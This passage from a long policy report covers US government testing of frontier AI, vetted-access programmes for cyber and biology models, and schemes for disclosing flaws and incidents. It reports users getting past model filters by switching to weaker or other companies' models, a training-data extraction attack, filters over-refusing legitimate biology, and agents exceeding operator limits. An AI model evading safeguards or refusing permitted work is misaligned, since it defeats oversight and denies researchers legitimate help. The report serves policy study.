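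The second finding is more valuable because it suggests that recognising a risk and acting on it are separate skills, and that training a model to recognise risks may not improve how it acts on them. The accuracy scores are harder to use. Scale presents DualChem as a way to learn how much a model helps a novice, but a claim of uplift needs a baseline, and the score of 67% comes without one. CAISSI evidently sees the need for better methods. In November 2026 it asked for public comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which "SI" is the government's new abbreviation for AI.

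Scale is keeping the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Scale isn't neutral either, since Meta bought 49% of it in 2025 and Meta's models are among those a government would want to test. Max Fenkell, who handles Scale's relations with governments, said that officials must do the analysis and make the policy decisions. That division of work is reasonable as long as the officials have enough staff to check what the company gives them.

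### Executive Order 14409

Until June 2026, American testing relied only on the agreements with the Commerce Department. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in networks, led the White House to speed up its plans. Officials disagreed about how far to go. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, they considered requiring government approval for new models, and an earlier draft of Trump's order gave the government 90 days to review each one. Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May, saying he worried that the order would hold the country back in competition with China. He signed a milder version on 2 June.

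*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which covers testing in section 3, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the system. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, while CISA helps protect civilian ones.

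Under section 3(a), the agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets this definition after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, the Defense Department.

Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework. Under 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. Under 3(b)(ii), it can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the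 public does. If a developer gives its partners a month with the model before releasing it publicly, the government could have two months, but the developer is not obliged to wait that long.

Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so neither a developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision nor someone harmed by a model that the NSA left out can use the order to sue.

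| | Agreements with CAISSI | Framework under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Commerce Department scientists | The director of the NSA |
| What they look for | National security risks, including cyberattacks | Hacking ability |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Criteria | Some methods and results published | Classified |
| Known members | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | No official list |
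| Power to block a release | None | None |

The order therefore does not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but has only mediocre hacking ability. Commerce, through NIST, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies must consult, although its centre had done the government's testing until the order.

### One agency in two roles

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. If the benchmark omits a type of attack, the people who overlooked it will also conclude that a model skilled in that attack isn't covered, and the developer can't point out the gap without seeing the test. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some outside checking is possible,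 but the agencies choose who does it.

The NSA also wants to use these models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying on 27 August, "We want access to all the models". According to officials who spoke to *The New York Times*, the NSA was already using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency with this interest is more likely to designate too many models than too few. That may be the better error for safety, but the NSA's interest also gives developers reason to fear that the agency will treat a safety test as an early look at a new weapon.

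Foreign developers have more reason to stay away, because handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency could cause them trouble with their own governments, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm also notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will reach the threshold, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually does when the federal government sets standards.

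### The August 2026 framework

The White House announced on Monday 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, and its staff went over it with companies the next day. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to set out the conditions for government access and the rules on trusted partners, but officials wouldn't say what was in it. Observers had expected to read it because officials had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. An official said the White House had no duty to broadcast something merely because it was unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details, and that even allied governments didn't know whether they might count as trusted partners.

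The press has reported two of its provisions. One is the exemption for open-weight models described earlier. The other concerns A/B testing, in which a developer gives different versions of a product to different people and compares the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft and jointly asked the government not to interfere with such tests during development, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If those tests include members of the public, some people could use a model before the government has finished examining it.

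It is harder to establish who has joined. AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. But attending a meeting doesn't commit a company to hand over a model, and the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Three weeks later, Kosiba wouldn't identify any participants or say whether a developer had yet given the NSA an unreleased model.

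Campus Technology argues that the government has other ways to make companies join, since it buys their products, funds research and controls exports. These would bring in companies that want federal contracts, but a company that doesn't sell to the government could still ignore the framework, and smaller firms would struggle to find out whether it applied to them. The Congressional Research Service notes that even if every company joined, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

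On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the administration to publish a technically sound framework. They asked which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal, and were willing to receive secret material in a classified annex. A writer at Semafor compared the arrangement unfavourably with drug approval and car safety, where nobody would accept a secret test, but thought the secrecy was less sinister than it looked because the government didn't yet have much of a method to disclose.

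The senators' request seems the right compromise. Exam boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the questions secret until the exam. The White House could likewise publish who judges a model, how long the evaluation takes, what happens when a model does badly and how to appeal, while the NSA keeps its hacking problems classified. Publishing those rules would not tell foreign hackers anything useful.

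### CAISSI without a director

The NSA's new role mattered more because the civilian testers at CAISSI were in trouble by the autumn. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

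Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. This claim is less certain than the rest because it depends on two anonymous sources who have left the government. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISSI more influence and money. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its findings, so outsiders couldn't tell if it did.

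The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks, and would keep the country in the lead.

CAISSI still publishes guidance for others on testing models and responding to incidents. On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. CAISSI's draft on uplift followed in November. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular model needs a report on that model, and CAISSI has stopped publishing those.

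### Independent assessors and other remedies

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long contracts. They already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts limit work for anyone else, so they don't depend on the developers' money. They would check the evaluation, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

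This would work well against pressure from developers but less well against pressure from the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for these centres. An assessor could be more independent if a different body chose it, or if it could publish a short statement whenever the NSA overruled it. The extra step would also use up some of the 30 days.

Companies could instead hire their own assessors. The October guidance advises them to bring in independent auditors and evaluators, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, so these audits work best as an addition to government testing.

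OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. The request is sound, though it also serves developers' own interests, because they would rather deal with a competent civilian tester than with differing state rules or an intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service leaves it to Congress whether to keep the voluntary approach or require evaluations of certain models before release. Only a law could make an unwilling developer submit to testing. Such a law would also need to provide funding, because the agencies are carrying out the June order from their existing budgets, and $10 million a year wouldn't pay for testing every leading model properly.

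## Giving vetted users access to restricted capabilities

The models that look most dangerous in these tests are often the ones that security teams and medical researchers most want to use. Since early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with this conflict by vetting users and giving those who pass access to capabilities that the public versions don't provide.

### Structured access

In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) set out the reasoning behind such programmes. A trained model is both a tool and information that can be copied. A developer that keeps the weights can let people use the model without giving them the information needed to copy it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

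He doubted that developers could get the same result by publishing some details and hiding others. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that tended to produce offensive replies. They published the model but left out the last piece of code it needed to write text. Readers either couldn't use the model or found substitute code online and could then use the model however they liked.

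Structured access relies on two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what, through the model's own refusals or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits. For example, a developer can keep the weights private and cap queries so that users cannot train a copy on the answers. With GPT-3, an early case of structured access, OpenAI classed some uses as generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

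Trusted access gives different users of one model different limits. Anthropic sells its latest model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 is for the general public and has filters that block or limit risky work in biology and computer security. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

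### From application to revocation

In OpenAI's cyber programme, for example, an organisation applies by describing its security work and the account it will use, and OpenAI may ask for evidence of its identity. Individuals must be adults with a paid subscription, prove who they are and register a physical security key, a small device needed to log in.

The key matters because vetting a person is useless if somebody else can use the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's credentials for an AI service and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

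Approved users then get one of two tiers, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red:

| Tier | What users get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary safeguards, which still allow reviewing and repairing code | Anyone, no application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on several general models, for defensive work such as analysing malicious software | Individuals and organisations |
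| Daybreak Red | Models specialised in hacking, and fewer refusals on the strongest general models, for staging attacks with the target's permission | Organisations only |

Even Red-tier users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to their customers. OpenAI's most advanced cyber model requires further approval.

Monitoring continues after approval. By default, Anthropic keeps users' prompts to Mythos models and the responses for 30 days to check for misuse. This is awkward for drug companies with secrets to protect, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would run these checks automatically on data held in the customer's own infrastructure.

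Revoking access is the simplest step. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary. Customers must also pay OpenAI's costs if someone sues over prohibited use of their access.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in early April 2026 instead of releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software could use the model to look for flaws in their own code. The aim was to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had similar models, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months.

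Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla's result was the most convincing because it fixed the flaws it found, 271 of them in Firefox 150. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

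Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. The model identified 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers, who had repaired 75, or 14%. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

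The software industry usually allows 90 days for a repair, so it was still early. The low number also reflects a limit of early access. A model can find flaws in hours, but users aren't protected until someone writes the repairs and they install them, so the head start helps an unpaid volunteer less than it helps Mozilla.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that were still open, but that reason disappears once the flaws are fixed. After five months, the security company VulnCheck couldn't reconcile Anthropic's public ledger with its claim that 421 flaws had been fixed. One list contained 70 entries from the standard catalogue of software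 flaws and another 82. VulnCheck still considers such AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

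### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started smaller and let more kinds of people apply. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they defend networks, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. By June the programme was part of a larger project, Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists its other parts, including a scheme with the security firm Trail of Bits to repair open-source software and another that lets approved companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare build OpenAI's cyber abilities into their own products. Small businesses may benefit most from this last part, because they can buy protection from a vetted supplier without being vetted themselves.

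OpenAI has reported less substantial results than Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's engineers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser and three critical ones in a widely used database. Because these results come from the model's developers, they don't show what vetted outsiders have done with it.

### Programmes for biology

OpenAI built a separate model for biology and announced it on 16 April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The company was working with Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research organisation. Applicants had to show that their research was legitimate and had a clear public benefit, that they had rules to prevent misuse, and that only approved staff could use the model. In September OpenAI opened the programme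 to eligible organisations worldwide.

OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested how well the model could predict what unpublished RNA sequences would do. The best of the model's ten attempts beat more than 95% of earlier scores by human experts. Choosing the best of ten overstates how well the model usually performs, but the result does suggest why scientists would accept the paperwork required for access.

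In May OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for vetted outside developers to use the model to prepare for pandemics and also offers it to federal agencies (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). Anthropic opened access later. When it released Fable 5.1, it announced that it had developed a biology programme with the US government, but it had not yet opened enrolment to scientists. By late November researchers could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

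### Five cases from Anthropic's misuse report

This vetting is needed because a filter can't judge every request by its content. The best evidence is Anthropic's September report, which described five cases of worrying biological research. In all five, the users disguised where they were or what they were doing.

In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its products. It banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days and changed the platform to send sensitive questions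 to other companies' more permissive models.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones. Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical.

The filters did much less in the other three cases. A reseller's customer used the far stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project would identify the genes that disable the body's defences and confirm that removing one of them weakened the virus. The results could help make a virus safer, but would be equally useful to someone who wanted to keep or strengthen the gene. The fourth researcher built a collection of animal venoms, and software to optimise them, to develop painkillers. The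 collection also included molecules that cause paralysis. The fifth redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons, so the filter let most of this work through.

Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The cases were suspicious mostly because of information outside the requests, such as the link to a military institute. A filter that checks one message at a time can't detect this information.

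However, some of the signs are weaker than they look. Anyone who wants to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it has to disguise their location, whatever their research. Anthropic banned the researchers in the last two cases for breaking its rules on location, not for their biology. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

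Anthropic concluded that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Its cases support the narrower claim that requests alone reveal too little. They also show how vetting could fail, since a state weapons programme can provide a real institute, qualified scientists and a plausible medical purpose. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work, so they could have filled in an application form truthfully.

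### What the filters cost honest scientists

Very few people who ask about dangerous biology want to hurt anyone, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks people with legitimate questions. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from someone with a harmful aim, and the filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 10% of the others. It will block about 1,100 legitimate requests for every harmful one. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the filter does even worse against a careful attacker, whose requests look just like a vaccine researcher's.

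Anthropic openly accepted this drawback when it released Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported on 7 August that a better filter had cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday questions about health and schoolwork. The company still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and admitted that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development. As an example of work that such a rule can block, it cited captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

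Companies' automatic filters may also be stopping the wrong work. Wintermute and 15 co-authors (2026) tested AI agents built from 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks based on published biology and 46 fictional tasks that hid a biological danger. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones. Many of the combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the filters, which acted before the model began to reason about the task. A filter that blocks legitimate work more often than concealed hazards is hard to defend, though the fictional hazards may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

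In May 2026, Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware described his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration", a remark quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its ordinary safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Scientists outside the sensitive fields may hardly notice such safeguards. On one test of scientific research, Anthropic's filtered Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

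### Who is left out

In June 2026 Glasswing had about 200 member organisations. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities, so Glasswing served at most one in a thousand of them. Both companies have since widened their programmes, but the conditions still favour large institutions.

Independent security researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red, although much of their work is staging authorised attacks. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which is harder for a two-person firm to show than for a bank. Open-source maintainers mostly receive reports of flaws that others found with the restricted model. Anthropic plans to give access to more maintainers of critical software and already offers its public models to others. But maintainers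 need people to write fixes at least as much as they need another way to find flaws.

AI companies have separate plans for universities, but these have gaps. Anthropic offers a discounted plan to heads of laboratories at academic and non-profit institutions, and up to $50,000 in credits for a project. When it announced the plan, biologists and chemists were still limited to its Opus models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic plan for the biology model that is open only to laboratories at American universities.

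Location matters even more outside the United States. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, complains that ordinary academics in Brazil and similar countries get blanket refusals while researchers at selected institutions do not. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is. In countries where a company offers no service, neither cancer researchers nor weapons scientists can apply for access, though the weapons scientists may have a government to pay for a way around the restriction.

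*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommended that universities and companies agree on standard rules for granting access. It suggested that the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives academics computing power, could write them. Shared rules would spare researchers from applying separately to every company, and small universities would at least know what they had to prove.

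### A safe harbour for independent testers

Testing whether a company's safeguards work means trying to break its rules. The company can close the account of a researcher who asks a model for something forbidden, just as it would close a criminal's. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that this threat discourages useful research. Companies' own access schemes don't solve this problem, since a company can favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

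"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies protect researchers who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting problems. A company would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour). To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people, or offer an independent appeal after a suspension.

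Europe has come closest to general adoption. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign its safety chapter not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service or misusing private data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta didn't. In the United States, the Copyright Office declined in October 2024 to recommend exempting such research from the law against bypassing digital locks, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. Anthropic has an access programme for outside researchers, but granting access doesn't commit the company not to retaliate if they publish something unwelcome.

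### Who should choose

Developers justify running these programmes mostly on practical grounds. They already hold the model and the records of its use, and without trusted access they would have to give a dangerous ability to everyone or to nobody. Anthropic has some evidence that limited access protects a model. Between February and September 2026 it detected seven Chinese companies trying to copy its public models by training on their answers, but it saw no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Anthropic is the only source for this, though, and it may have missed some attempts.

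The case against letting private companies decide who gets access is that they have interests of their own. They sell the capabilities they restrict, and they may find it easier to trust a large customer than a critic. Access is also commercially valuable, since a software firm that gets Mythos can repair its products months before a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's terms for biologists give the company sole discretion over suspensions. After Anthropic's September report, the American congressman Greg Casar objected that the country was relying on AI companies "to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams.

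Shevlane anticipated part of this complaint. He denied that giving everyone a technology spreads power evenly, because the strong often gain most from it. Selling handcuffs more widely, for example, would not give everyone the power to make arrests. He argued that people would gain more influence if governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. He also suggested a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use what. This would help small developers, which can't afford their own vetting departments.

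Executive Order 14409 gives the American government a say in who gets access. In the Federal Register text, Section 3(b)(iii) lists secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure as the aims of giving "trusted partners" early access to the most capable hacking models. Another section tells CISA to help smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including these models where appropriate. A rural hospital that writes no software will probably benefit more from its suppliers having the model than from having it itself, but the order at least names the kind of organisation that companies tend to overlook.

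The order doesn't define "trusted partner". The Federation of American Scientists objects that without public criteria, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. It proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company could then qualify because it runs a water supply, without needing contacts in government or at an AI company. Like the rules for government testing, these criteria could be public without helping hackers. A rejected applicant could also cite them in an appeal, provided that someone other than the developer heard it.

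## Sharing warnings about misuse, vulnerabilities and incidents

A vetted organisation that uses a restricted model to find a dangerous flaw still has to tell someone who can fix the flaw. Computer security has had a procedure for this for decades, and most plans for sharing warnings about AI draw on it.

### Reporting a flaw in software

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a problem before telling the public. A finder, often an independent researcher, privately reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software. The vendor checks the report and writes a patch. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many products, the finder can turn to a coordinator. In the United States this is usually the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs a reporting platform called VINCE for CISA, the civilian cybersecurity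 agency. The platform accepts anonymous reports, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

The person who finds a software flaw normally gives the vendor a deadline, often 90 days, and then publishes the flaw whether or not a patch exists. Without a deadline, a vendor could ignore an embarrassing report while criminals found the same flaw.

The procedure works for some problems in AI models too. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found a trick that made ChatGPT recite parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. But they warned that blocking one trick doesn't fix the underlying weakness, because the model has still memorised the data.

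### When nobody can patch the finding

Suppose evaluators find that a new model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The developer can add filters or hold the model back, but a rival's model will probably have the same ability within months. Lasting protection has to come from DNA suppliers, vaccine makers and health ministries, and the developer may not know whom to call at any of them.

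The disclosure deadline also loses its purpose, because publication puts no useful pressure on a vendor who has nothing to patch, and it tells attackers which model to try. The date that matters is when attackers get an equally capable model, which may be four to seven months away for open-weight models.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts coordinated disclosure to dual-use AI. Its proposal, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, has three roles. Finders are AI developers, evaluators they hire, government testers and independent researchers. They report to a coordinator, preferably a government office, which judges how serious each report is and passes the important ones on to defenders. Defenders, who act on the reports, include government agencies, other AI companies, DNA suppliers and firms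 that rent out computing power.

In the report's example from computer security, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in power, water and other systems and get them patched. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

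Project Glasswing followed much of this scenario in 2026, except that Anthropic chose the defenders. The scenario proved optimistic about repairs, because volunteers couldn't fix flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them. A second example in the report is an open-source biology tool that gradually gets better at designing pathogens. No developer can withhold it, so the government can only follow its progress and prepare countermeasures.

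The report estimates that the coordinator would at first need only about $8 million a year for 15 staff, who would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies. That is roughly 7 to 67 reports per person, few enough for someone to read each one carefully. Software flaws are reported in far greater numbers, so one office using the same methods for both would soon be overwhelmed.

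A vague definition of a dangerous capability could still overwhelm the coordinator with reports. Many of the experts complained that nobody had defined the term precisely. One company might report everything because it fears punishment for silence, while another might report nothing because it isn't sure the law protects its report. The paper recommended that Congress make reporting compulsory, with legal protection for companies and whistleblowers. At the time, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, already required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department.

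### Outside researchers who find flaws in models

The think tank also asked developers to set up a way for independent researchers to report dangerous capabilities. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, some of whom had proposed the safe harbour for testers, made more detailed proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of good conduct for testers, and developer-run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and protect researchers from legal action.

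Their third recommendation was shared infrastructure for passing reports on to everyone affected. Ordinary software has one vendor or a handful, but a technique that defeats one AI company's safeguards often works on other companies' models and on every product built with them. A researcher who writes to a single developer therefore leaves most affected companies uninformed. A central hub would solve that, but it would also hold a collection of working attacks on models that developers can't fully repair, so it would need rules about who sees each report, like the tiers for the DNA-screening data.

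### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading companies have part of this infrastructure. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about risks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a NIST workshop in May, sorts the information to be shared into three kinds. Vulnerabilities and weaknesses are exploitable flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to get into models or tamper with them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or hacking. The Forum therefore accepts that a capability can deserve a warning even when the software has no flaw.

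The Forum takes no part in compulsory reporting, and advises against designing a sharing scheme that triggers legal reporting duties by accident. Companies would share less if every message to a rival might set off a legal reporting deadline. But a serious warning can pass among the members without reaching a government or a company outside the Forum. When the agreement was announced, xAI and all the Chinese developers were outside it.

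The slides give no figures on how often members use the channel. Anthropic warned other AI companies about the chikungunya requests in its September misuse report, but that warning may not have gone through the Forum. For now, outsiders have little evidence for judging how useful the agreement is.

### Gold Eagle

The American government's newest channel for sharing warnings deals with software flaws. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scanning of software, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first, and distribute the patches.

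The White House announced an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July. Officials wouldn't say which companies had joined, according to CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). In August, CISA unveiled software that receives reports of flaws found by AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards become cases in VINCE and then go through the usual disclosure procedure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

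SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't require companies to make them. An official promised that industry and government engineers would work on fixes together. That promise may matter more than sorting reports, because Project Glasswing had already been held back more by a shortage of people to write patches than by false alarms.

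*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026) reports security experts' doubts about Gold Eagle. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, said that it can only prevent duplicate scanning among participants, and that the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a single store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target, since a spy who broke in would get the flaws of a thousand projects at once. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor saw no need for the clearinghouse and would rather restore CISA's staff and the partnerships that the administration has cut.

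Even so, Moussouris thought that a clearinghouse would be valuable if it confirmed reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard thought government's best role was to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. Government also knows things that volunteers don't, such as which industries foreign hackers are currently attacking, and can tell a maintainer with forty reports which one to fix first. Speed matters because attackers had a working method an average of seven days before the patch, according to the security firm Mandiant.

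### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that deal with AI agents breaking into other people's systems. Gold Eagle has no role in such incidents. The practices apply mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision.

A lawyer's account in the National Law Review sets out two new definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. A control incident originates in the AI system, unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event does not count as a control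 incident.

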